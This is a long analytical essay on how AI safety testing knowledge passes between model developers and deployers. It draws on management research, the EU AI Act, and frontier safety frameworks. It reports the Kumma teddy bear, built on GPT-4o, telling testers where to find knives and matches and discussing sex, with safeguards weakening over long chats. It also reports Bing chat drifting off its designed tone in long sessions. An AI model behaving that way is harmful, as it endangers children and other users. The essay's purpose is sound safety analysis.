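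Microsoft wrote in a blog post on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke answers outside the tone it had designed. It suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day.

All of that is documented, but it is much less clear whether the handoff between the two companies caused the problem. One popular theory was that Microsoft received the model before OpenAI had finished its safety training. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training, which fits the theory, but the report relied on unnamed sources. Microsoft's instructions, or the web pages the chatbot read while answering, could also have contributed.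 Neither company has published a comparison of the same model with and without Microsoft's additions, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since Microsoft had had an AI red team since 2018.

The second product was FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested it for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published that November. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy took the bear off sale, announced a safety audit, and was selling it again before the end of the month.

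The bear probably gave these answers because FoloToy put a model made for older users into a toy for children. OpenAI did not intend its own chatbot for anyone under 13, so the model's safeguards were mainly meant for people older than the bear's users. This explanation is an inference, because PIRG tested the bear from outside and could not see what instructions or filters FoloToy had added, or whether the company had tested long conversations. The testers were also adults who raised some of the topics themselves, so the report can't show how often a child would have heard such answers.

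OpenAI's rules already forbade endangering children, but the company acted only after outsiders published their results. It could at least cut off FoloToy's access, because FoloToy was renting the model. A developer that had released the weights could not have done so.

### Why the knowledge doesn't move cheaply in either direction

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like those in his conversation would be impossible to discover in the lab. A study of factory machines helps to explain why. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) examines where people solve technical problems when the information they need is spread across different places. It defines the stickiness of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form a particular person can use. This cost depends partly on the people involved,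 so the same test report may be less sticky for a bank with a security team than for a clinic without one.

Szulanski objected to measuring stickiness by cost because companies seldom know what an easy transfer would have cost, but cost is still the natural measure for deciding where to do a piece of work. The cost of transfer can be large even when both sides cooperate fully. In 26 international technology transfers that von Hippel cites, it ranged from 2 to 59 per cent of the total project cost and averaged 19 per cent.

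The factory study, which von Hippel did with Marcie Tyre, followed 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked two or three hours' drive from the plants that used them. They visited a plant to watch a machine fail, studied the results in their laboratory, and often had to go back for more. The work moved between plant and laboratory about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. No single fact about the plant was hard to send, but nobody knew which facts the laboratory needed until someone had investigated at the plant, so avoiding the trips would have meant sending a description of practically everything there.

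A hospital that deploys a chatbot may not know which facts about its work the developer needs. Its nurses could easily report that patients call a certain drug by an old brand name, but they have no reason to mention it until the chatbot confuses the drug with another one. The developer's engineers, in turn, know of many quirks in the model, some of them new to the latest version, but can't tell which would matter on a ward. A complete list would be too long for the hospital to use, and a shorter one might omit a quirk that harms a patient.

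Staufer and colleagues found this arrangement in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use, its customers can't inspect the underlying model, and neither side fully sees what the other has contributed. OpenAI, which supplies the model, also holds some of the knowledge.

### Where testing should happen

Von Hippel observed that companies often avoid going back and forth by dividing a problem into parts that each need knowledge from only one place. For example, it works well for one company to design an aeroplane's body and another its engine, but if one designed the front half of both and the other the back half, they would need to talk constantly.

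In a sensible division of AI testing, the developer would test whatever depends mainly on the model, such as its knowledge of biological weapons or its general tendency to deceive. The developer can do this once for all its customers. The deployer would test the finished product, because only the deployer has its real instructions, tools and permissions together. Staufer and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's risks depend on the tools it can use and how independently it acts, and they warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers false assurance.

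The deployer still needs some of the developer's know-how to do its part. Von Hippel's example of how to provide it comes from custom computer chips. Customers used to describe the chip they wanted, receive an expensive prototype, find faults and send it back. Manufacturers then put their knowledge of what the factory could make into design software, so customers could design and simulate chips themselves. A developer could similarly package its testing knowledge as software that generates difficult conversations, checks an agent's use of tools and warns about the model's known weaknesses.

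Whether the software is worth the money depends on the number of deployers. Suppose it costs U to build and each deployer spends c learning to use it, while sending the developer's testers to learn about one deployer's setting costs L. With n deployers, the software is cheaper if U + nc < nL, or n > U/(L − c). If U is $5 million, L is $60,000 and c is $10,000, the software is cheaper when there are more than 100 deployers. A developer with thousands of business customers should therefore build the software, while one that supplies ten hospitals should visit them.

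Von Hippel argued that the more often customers need a manufacturer's knowledge, the more reason the manufacturer has to make it easy to use. This assumes that somebody would otherwise pay to move the knowledge. A developer that would never have sent testers to a small clinic saves nothing by building software for the clinic, and most of the harm from a bad chatbot falls on the clinic and its patients. The developer may still build the software to win customers or to prevent accidents that would damage its reputation.

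Some problems will need both the developer and the deployer, however they divide the work. Passing a problem back and forth saves effort only if the things they send each other are easier to transfer than the knowledge behind them. A Danish bakery developing a frozen cake for a British food chain sent five versions over three months, and the chain baked and tasted them and sent comments. Nobody had to teach the bakers about the kind of British social occasion the cake was for. Similarly, a hospital could send the developer a transcript in which the chatbot confused two drugs, without explaining how the ward works, though it would have to remove the patient's details. The developer could then look for the cause and send back a corrected version to test.

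### What reaches deployers and the public

The AI Agent Index is the best recent measure of what companies disclose about finished agents. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, including eight about safety and testing, as of 31 December 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56 per cent. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

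Agents aimed at companies were the least documented, with 66 per cent of their safety entries empty, compared with 60 per cent for agents that operate a web browser and 44 per cent for chat products. The makers of business agents tended to treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. Many offered optional safeguards and left customers to set them up, which a bank with a security team can reasonably be expected to do but a small clinic may not be able to. The three big developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published much more, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety entries.

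The index uses only public information, so a company with an empty entry may have done testing it didn't publish, and a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but they sent substantive comments on only four of the 30. The index also describes products as they stood almost a year ago, and companies may have published more since.

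Models are hardly better documented. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment of large developers, found them most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens after release, including how people use the models and with what effects. They usually published some safety test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and assessed companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time.

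A developer with many customers can see which kinds of product go wrong, but a new deployer can't learn from this if the developer keeps information about use after release secret. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored above average, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions than consumers do, but a comparison of a few companies can't establish why.

### What European law will require

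The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to divide safety duties between developers and deployers. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system in its work. A bank that builds its own assistant on a rented model can be both. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates four roles: companies that supply general models, companies that fine-tune them, companies that build them into products, and companies that use the products. Even this division may be too simple. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

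The AI Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. The original provider then has to give the deployer technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and let the deployer test the system. This would pass on some of the developer's knowledge that is hardest to transfer. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many developers may find it easier to add that statement to their terms than to help.

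Under a separate rule, a company that supplies a model or tool for use in another company's high-risk system must agree in writing with that company on what information, access and help it will provide. Neither rule removes trade secret protection, so disputes over how much a developer must reveal seem likely.

Deployers also have to pass information back to developers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must report any serious incident to the provider immediately.

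As of December 2026, neither article applies. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A bank could launch a loan-scoring system in November 2027 and not have to comply for years. The regulation also specifies what the original provider must share and allows fines for breaching either information-sharing duty.

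Some rules that affect the handoff already apply. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models, and a voluntary code sets out how. Providers and deployers must also support their staff in learning about AI, though before the Omnibus weakened this duty they had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 despite the delay to the high-risk rules. In most cases, people must now be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. Some agents will have to change, because Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing this by default.

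The delay gives deployers time to prepare, though some may not realise that they need to. A compliance consultant wrote in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that many companies read the provider's duties and conclude that safety is "the vendor's job". This is one consultant's impression, and compliance consultants have a reason to find gaps. The case of FoloToy's bear suggests that this attitude would have serious consequences.

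### Whether safety experts should work mainly for developers

The dispute over who should do safety work is partly about where a small number of experts can do the most good. There is a strong case for having them work at developers. Some research requires a model's weights and training history, which few outsiders can access. A developer can also watch for the same attack across thousands of customers, each of which sees only the attempts on its own product. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so improving one of these models can make many products safer at once, including those of deployers that do no safety work.

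In *Economics of Product Development by Users*, von Hippel accepts that people who solve many problems of one kind get better at it, which is a reason to send such problems to specialists. But he argues that two costs often outweigh this advantage: the cost of moving local information to the specialist, and the cost that arises because a supplier's interests differ from the user's. A developer's safety team might be better than a hospital's at finding faults in chatbots, but it would know less about the patients and would have to put the developer's priorities first.

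Older industries seem to support spreading safety expertise beyond the manufacturer. Boeing and Airbus employ many safety engineers, but airlines have safety departments too. In 2011 American bank regulators told banks to check the statistical models they used, including those they had bought. These examples show that the manufacturer's safety work was not considered enough, but not how much of that work should move to the operator. An airline can also take an engine apart, whereas a deployer that rents a model can't look inside it. And regulators required much of this work, so operators might not have done it unprompted.

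Ng and colleagues classified the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025. They found 8 to 12 times as many papers about making models safe in training as about safeguards for deployed systems. The imbalance would remain even if many titles were misclassified. But it probably overstates the difference in actual work, because engineers who set permissions or review an agent's logs seldom write papers for these conferences.

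Much of the disagreement comes from thinking about different harms. If the main danger is a model that helps make a biological weapon or deliberately evades human control, safety expertise is more useful at the developer, and losing a specialist to a bank would be a real loss. If the main danger is a bad decision about a loan or a patient, banks and hospitals need people who understand lending and medicine, most of whom would never have worked for a developer anyway. Agents that can move money or change records are harder to place in either group, because the harm may depend equally on what the model tends to do and on what the deployer lets it do.

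Developers can't finish the safety work while making the model, because the product doesn't exist yet. But not every deployer needs a specialist in how models work. A hospital could leave most of the specialist work to the developer and have a nurse and a security engineer test the chatbot before each update reaches patients. These testers would need to be able to stop the update and know whom to call at the developer when something goes wrong.

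## Copying a practice exactly or adapting it first

A hospital that wants to test its chatbot the way a developer tests a model can copy the developer's procedure exactly or first adapt it to its own patients and staff. Most research on companies that reproduce their own methods in new places favours copying first, even when the recipient will have to change things later. The intuitive reason to adapt first is that the developer never tested anything quite like the hospital's product.

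### The template and the Arrow core

*Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) sets out the main theory. It divides the work of companies that open many similar outlets, such as McDonald's, into two phases. The company first finds out by trial which way of doing business succeeds. It then stops changing its methods and copies them on a large scale.

Ideally, the company would copy only what Winter and Szulanski call the Arrow core, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) describes it as the full and correct specification of what a company must copy, including the settings where it will work. Nobody knows this specification in advance, so a company learns about it by opening outlets and seeing how they do. Even that can mislead, because two outlets with the same core can get different results in different surroundings (Bengtsson and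 Lindkvist, *Replication*).

Winter and Szulanski therefore advise copying a template, a working example that the recipient can observe. A successful outlet must contain the core, along with many details that don't matter. Copying everything wastes some effort but is less likely to leave out something essential.

The template also helps when a copy goes wrong, because the recipient can look for differences between the copy and the original. Each deliberate change makes this search harder. A recipient that has made 30 changes has 30 possible causes to check, plus 435 pairs of changes that might cause harm only in combination. *Getting It Right the Second Time* (Szulanski and Winter, 2002) applies the theory by advising managers to copy a practice exactly and modify it only once the copy is running.

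### Intel's Copy Exactly rule

Intel followed this advice before anyone had published the theory. Making a chip takes many steps that affect each other, and as chips became smaller, tiny differences between factories began to matter. In one case, the length of a cooling hose had catastrophic effects. Intel's factories had been free to improve a process while copying it, and for one generation of chips this freedom led to long delays. A reliability problem held up a new factory for three months, and matching the original production line's yield (the share of chips that work) took about a year.

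In the 1990s, Intel told its factories to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe. They could make exceptions only if an exact copy was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. European factories, for example, had to allow for a different supply voltage.

Many engineers disliked the rule because their training and their employers had always rewarded them for making improvements. In a talk transcribed in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive recalls someone asking whether the staff could vote on it. He agreed, but said he had 22 votes, enough to outvote the 21 people he had counted in the room.

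Two new factories then matched the original line's yield from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal wiring, engineers only had to review the few permitted exceptions and look for copying errors. Within a week they traced the fault to a typing mistake in a machine setting. Intel also forbade factories to correct a bad measurement by adjusting another setting, because that could hide the original error and create a new one.

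This is good evidence that exact copying makes faults easier to find, but weaker evidence about its effect on yields, because Intel had also gained experience between the two generations and had no comparison factory that worked without the rule. Intel also had advantages that AI companies usually lack. It owned all the factories, so it could order them to cooperate, and its engineers could measure whether a chip worked. Intel didn't apply the rule to developing new processes, which required experimentation.

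### Tests in offices and franchises

Researchers have tested the theory mainly in companies that sell office equipment and services. *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) reports an eight-year study of Rank Xerox, the European arm of Xerox, as it made three attempts to spread practices across 15 countries. The company's use of templates varied between attempts, which made the study a repeated-treatment quasi-experiment. If results improve when a treatment starts, worsen when it stops and improve when it returns, a steady trend can't easily explain the pattern. Jensen and Szulanski compared how fully the national units adopted the practices and how well those units then performed.

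The results favoured templates. The research at Rank Xerox also found that a template helped to persuade people, an effect that was not part of the original theory. A sales manager who doubts a method will find it harder to dismiss if an office in another country already uses it. But there were only three attempts, and other differences between them, such as the managers or the practices themselves, could have affected the results.

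Szulanski and Jensen (2006), in *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, studied what happened when recipients made early changes to a franchise system transferred across borders. They used "presumptive adaptation" to mean changes that leave the recipient unable to use the original to diagnose problems. A network that adapted the system in this way stopped growing, whereas close copying led to very rapid growth.

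*Growing through copying* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2008) measured how closely Mail Boxes Etc. licensees in 23 countries copied the company's plan. Each licensee bought the right to build a network of shops in their country and received a 52-week plan with 335 steps. According to BYU Marriott School of Management's *When innovation hurts* (2009), following 33 more steps was associated with about 20 more shops over eight years. The Austrian licensee decided that the country was too different for the American plan and recruited more sophisticated shop owners, who expected higher returns than the business could give, and growth slowed. The Canadian licensee also thought the plan was imperfect but copied it for four years before changing it, and built the company's second-largest network.

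According to the same summary, completing the whole plan rather than half of it, which was the average, was associated with 163 more shops. At 20 shops for every tenth of the plan, the other half would account for only about 100. The last steps may add more shops than the earlier ones, or the 163 may be an extrapolation to a level of copying that few licensees reached. Licensees who followed more of the plan may also simply have been more diligent. After eight years the advantage of copying faded, and fitting the local market became more important.

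In the largest study, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012) examined whether individual franchise outlets survived. *How to Replicate Success*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that an earlier version of the research covered nearly 2,500 outlets opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed. Headquarters recommended 12 products and the share of an outlet's revenue each should bring in, from 36 per cent for the most important to 2 per cent for the least. An outlet whose sales differed from this mix by one standard deviation, a substantial but not extreme difference, had twice the risk of failing.

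Only about 4 per cent of all outlets closed, so most of those that deviated stayed in business even if deviating doubled the risk of closure. Some may also have deviated because they were already in trouble and looking for something that would sell. The researchers controlled for past growth, outlet size and nearby competitors, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They had no cost data, so they couldn't tell whether some adapted outlets made more profit.

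Szulanski's survey of 122 transfers within companies found that adapted practices were harder to move, but this evidence is less convincing. Jensen and Szulanski (2004) had expected adaptation to help practices cross borders. They measured adaptation with seven questions, including whether the recipient had made unnecessary changes and whether it had ignored experts' advice. Answers to these questions would probably correlate with difficulty even if sensible adaptation helped. Another question asked whether unexpected local conditions had forced changes, in which case the difficulty may have caused the adaptation. Respondents also answered too early in the practice's life to know whether the changes helped later.

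These studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because the same small group of researchers wrote all of them and the anonymous franchise in the 2012 study closely resembles Mail Boxes Etc. All the recipients belonged to the source company or had a contract with it, and they could see fairly soon whether a shop was making money. The case for copying first is therefore fairly strong for a proven practice with visible results, but a test for rare catastrophic behaviour operates in conditions much less like those in the studies.

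### When principles or local knowledge work better

A source can also teach principles, which Baden-Fuller and Winter describe as explaining why a method works, letting the recipient try it and commenting on the mistakes. With a template, the recipient watches closely and copies without asking why. *Replicating Organizational Knowledge* (2005) compares the two approaches using long case studies of two organisations. Under some conditions, principles were as fast and cheap as templates and gave results of similar quality. Winter also helped write the original theory, which makes this concession more persuasive, but two cases can't show how common those conditions are.

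In *Principles or templates?*, Oldroyd, Morris and Dotson (2019) found that, across 237 international consulting projects, using principles went with better responses to customers' needs, while using templates went with lower costs. Experienced managers tended to choose principles. The study was not quite a test of Winter and Szulanski's advice, because it looked at written knowledge. Its templates were probably more like a form a consultant fills in than an office a consultant can visit.

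Applied to AI, their results suggest that a bank with experienced testers might do better with an explanation of why the developer tests long conversations separately. A clinic with no testers might not know how to use that explanation and would do better with a procedure it can run. But developers often don't know why their procedures work, and without knowing that they can't replace a procedure with principles.

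Some settings may be too new for any existing template to fit. *Redesigning routines for replication*, by Gupta, Hoopes and Knott, argues that a company entering a completely new context may have to redesign a routine before using it there. The redesign they studied failed, so the paper is better evidence of the problem than of a solution.

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) raise a deeper objection to copying. They interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including police, companies, researchers and organisations that support survivors. Everyone in this field wants to prevent exploitation, but they disagree about what responsible action requires. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that people work out what a principle means while choosing the system's data, labels and uses, rather than settling its meaning first and then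 applying it well or badly.

Some software treats certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Investigators might accept some false alarms to find more victims. A support organisation might regard each false alarm as a harm, because it could lead to surveillance of someone who had done nothing wrong. If the support organisation copied the investigators' test exactly, it would also copy their decision about which mistakes matter.

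Do-Ngoc and Carmel deliberately interviewed a varied group, so their results can show that definitions of harm differ but not how often. They also didn't compare organisations that copied a practice with organisations that developed their own. Their argument is strong against copying somebody else's definition of failure, but much weaker against copying the method of checking for failures, such as running each test several times or having two people read the doubtful answers.

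### Safety cases, evaluation software and specifications

Developers share several things that look like templates, but they work as templates only if a recipient can see the practice in use and check its own version against it.

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim, such as that staff can safely use a model inside the company, into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases in November 2026, and it also requires a review before staff start using a research model and another before the model is released. Other developers can now copy this plan, but to copy the practice they would need to see how reviewers look for weak points in an argument and what happens when they find one.

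*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, outlines an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The outline is useful for a developer to fill in, but it isn't a working example. Anthropic came closer to providing one in 2025, when it published an assessment of the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, together with critical reviews by one of its own teams and by METR. Readers could see a real argument, the evidence for it and informed objections to it, but not the meetings where people decided what to do about the objections.

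When people produce a safety document without following the practice behind it, they can miss fatal dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and said it had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

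Of the three, shared evaluation software is closest to a real template, at least for measurement. Inspect, a free program that the AI Security Institute released in 2024, lets different organisations run the same test in the same way. If the source also publishes its results for a model that everyone can use, a recipient can run the test on that model to check whether it gets about the same score, much as Intel compared measurements from two factories. The software can't show whether the people who check the grader at each organisation use the same judgement.

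Some developers publish specifications of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The Model Spec includes examples of good and bad answers, which anyone can compare with what the models do. But a specification only describes the practice, which consists of training a model to follow the rules, finding cases where the rules conflict, and revising them. A rival could adopt the entire text and still not know how to train a model to follow it.

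A recipient that looks for templates among similar organisations may need only a few. Lawrence (2025), in *Replication using templates*, studied a large American retail chain and found that choosing a few templates that performed very well mattered more than choosing many, at least when the stores or their settings were similar. A hospital might therefore gain more from spending a week with one hospital that tests its chatbot well than from collecting procedures from a dozen. But it would first have to identify a hospital that tests well, which is much harder than identifying the store with the highest sales.

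### A pharmacy copies a developer's test

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a developer's model to answer questions about medicines. The developer has shared a test of 1,000 conversations in which simulated users try to get dangerous advice. A second model grades the answers, two employees read every failure, and a named manager can stop the release. The developer's model failed in 40 conversations. The numbers in this example are invented.

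The pharmacy first runs the test on the same version of the model, without its own instructions or data, and gets 90 failures. If the true failure rate were 4 per cent in both runs, chance would produce a gap of more than about 17 failures only one time in 20 (1.96 × √(2 × 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 17), so the pharmacy has probably copied something wrongly. Its staff find that they used an old version of the grading instructions. After correcting this, they get 43 failures. They could have reached a similar number by making the grader more lenient, but that would have left the error in place and made the match meaningless.

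Next, the pharmacy runs the same test on its own chatbot and gets 70 failures. Since it changed nothing else, the increase must come mainly from what it added to the model, perhaps an instruction always to give a direct answer. The pharmacy fixes this before adding conversations written by its pharmacists to the test, such as one in which a customer confuses two medicines with similar names.

If the pharmacy had rewritten the test first, it would have had a single failure rate and couldn't have told whether the failures came from copying errors, a weak chatbot or harder questions. The table shows which parts of the test the pharmacy should keep and which it should change.

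| Part of the procedure | First run | Once the copy works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | Keep the developer's | Add the pharmacists' own, but keep the old ones for comparison |
| System under test | Keep the developer's version of the model | Change to the pharmacy's chatbot |
| Grading instructions | Keep | Add harms that the pharmacists identify |
| People who read the failures | Change, because the pharmacy has different staff, but have them practise on answers the developer has already judged | Include a pharmacist |
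| Acceptable number of failures | Keep the developer's result as the target for the copy | Set a stricter limit for advice that could poison someone |
| Power to stop a release | Give it to someone at the pharmacy | Keep |

The last row has to change immediately, as the supply voltage did for Intel in Europe, because the developer's manager has no authority over the pharmacy. But someone at the pharmacy should still hold that power. If the pharmacy made the test purely advisory, the change would look like a small local adjustment but would remove what may be the most important part of the practice.

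This approach requires the developer to share the full test, its results and the exact version of the model, and the pharmacy to spend time on a test that doesn't yet cover its own customers. If the pharmacy stops after the first run for lack of time or interest, it will know only that it can reproduce the developer's results. The pharmacy should therefore finish all the steps before the chatbot reaches customers, and budget for the pharmacists' part from the start.

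Exact copying also creates a security risk that franchises hardly face. If every pharmacy tested with only the developer's 1,000 conversations, they would all miss the same faults, and an attacker who found one could exploit it everywhere. The conversations each pharmacy adds later help prevent this and also make the test fit that pharmacy.

### When the template expires

The Canadian licensee could spend four years copying before it changed anything. A deployer has much less time, because developers replace their models every few months. By the time the pharmacy has reproduced the test, the developer may have withdrawn the model and rewritten half the test conversations.

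Some parts of a template go out of date sooner than others. Attack prompts may stop working within weeks. The argument in Goemans and colleagues' outline holds only until a model becomes capable of serious cyberattacks, so OpenAI could not have used it for Astra, which met the company's "Critical" threshold in September 2026. Rules for settling a disagreement between two graders, or for who can stop a release, should change much more slowly. A recipient with little time should copy these rules most carefully and expect to replace the prompts.

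IKEA has faced a milder version of the choice between copying and adapting. Foss and Anna Jonsson found that the company kept exploring while it opened new stores, rather than following Winter and Szulanski's advice to perfect a formula and then freeze it. It encouraged employees to question proven solutions and had special units for sharing what they learned. *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (D'Adderio, 2014) reports a three-year study of an electronics company as it moved production of a computer server between sites. Staff had to match the original exactly while also improving it. They kept a separate set of routines for each goal and shifted their effort between them as the pressures changed.

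Intel also allowed improvements, but normally introduced them at the original line and the new factories within a week of each other so that the lines still matched. Developers could do something similar by numbering each version of a test, explaining what changed and sending the new version to all their deployers at once. Deployers could keep their own additions in a separate file so that updates wouldn't erase them.

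When both the model and the test change, either could affect the score. The pharmacy can separate the two effects by running the old and new tests on both models. Suppose the old model fails 4 per cent of the old test and 9 per cent of the new one, while the new model fails 2 per cent of the old test and 5 per cent of the new one. The new model is safer on both tests. But someone who compared only the old model's result on the old test with the new model's result on the new test would see failures rise from 4 to 5 per cent and conclude that the new model was less safe.

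This comparison is possible only while the old model is available. Developers could help by keeping old versions available for a few months after replacing them, or by also publishing test results for a model whose weights anyone can download. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a deployer could use it to check its copy of a test years later, even though the model would be out of date.

To keep the practice working through these changes, the recipient also has to learn how the source updates it. The pharmacy could ask to watch the developer prepare for one new model, from choosing which tests to retire to deciding whether the results are good enough for release. It would then see how to update a test, which it can't learn from a copy of the current one. The developer may still be learning how to do this, and if so the pharmacy will copy some of its mistakes.

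## From written commitment to daily routine

The pharmacy's test protects customers only if somebody still runs it two years later, when the manager who introduced it has left and a product is overdue for release. Staff often stop following a practice at this point, even though the documents describing it are still in force.

### Policies adopted for appearance

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations in the same field have such similar formal structures even when their daily work differs. They argued that organisations often adopt a policy because governments, customers and professions consider it proper, whether or not it improves the work. Having the policy makes them look legitimate, which attracts money and deflects criticism. But a general rule tends to interfere with particular jobs, so the organisation keeps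 the rule on paper and lets its staff carry on as before, a practice known as decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupling depends on nobody looking closely. Organisations therefore avoid inspection and define success loosely, as when a hospital counts the patients it treats instead of those it cures. A bank that promises to "review" every AI system can similarly count reviews. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because managers usually assume in good faith that their colleagues follow the policy.

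Their article was theoretical, but later researchers measured the gap. James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) studied American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Investors liked these announcements, but many of the companies never carried out the plans. This was more common at companies whose top executives had more power over the board, and at companies that had done it before or had ties to others that had. The effect of these ties suggests that companies can learn decoupling from each other, just as they learn practices.

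An organization can also start following a policy it adopted for show. András Tilcsik (2010) followed a post-communist government agency whose leaders adopted a formal budgeting method largely for appearances and hired people to operate it. The new staff believed in the method, and as their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to use it. A developer that publishes a safety policy to please a government may likewise hire people who take the policy seriously. Tilcsik studied only one agency, though, and staff who believe in a policy can give up and leave.

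### Keeping a practice in use

A company can also abandon a practice that it adopted sincerely. Its ability to keep a practice going, called retentive capacity, depends on routine work such as training newcomers, keeping records and noticing when people skip a step. If a quarter of a red team leaves each year, only about 42 per cent of the original members remain after three years, so the team needs a way to teach its methods even if nobody outside it asks to learn them.

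Michigan's intensive care units show that a practice can last. Three years after a programme to reduce bloodstream infections began there, Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues (2010) found an average of 1.1 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, slightly below the rate at 18 months. The organisers had asked units to teach the procedures to new staff, keep collecting infection figures every month, and report them to the people responsible. Ninety of the original 103 units took part in this later phase. The other 13 may have done worse, and there was no comparison group, but the result is still strong evidence against the idea that such improvements always fade.

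The units had an advantage because central lines hardly changed in three years. In that time, a developer's monitoring routine has to continue through several new models, new training methods and reorganised teams. Each change gives people a reasonable excuse to suspend the routine until things settle down, which may never happen at an AI company.

### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case in AI of a type of written commitment that spread quickly. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had published one a year later. Another 13 had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one by February 2025.

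METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 16 companies that signed the commitments at Seoul and four that joined afterwards. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and METR compared the frameworks' contents.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Measures to prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
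| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies included the least demanding elements, such as a process for updates. Fewer promised to stop development or to test models at their strongest, which can set a company back months or make it give up a product. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, but there are also innocent explanations. Cohere, for example, writes more about malicious code and discriminatory outputs than about catastrophes, so it would have less use for a rule on halting development.

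The frameworks also differ in how they handle each element. Microsoft uses qualitative capability levels because it wants flexibility while the science is immature, whereas xAI relies heavily on quantitative test scores. Either choice is defensible, but frameworks with the same headings can require very different amounts of work.

### What the framework scores measure

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI measured these differences in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others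 checked it for consistency.

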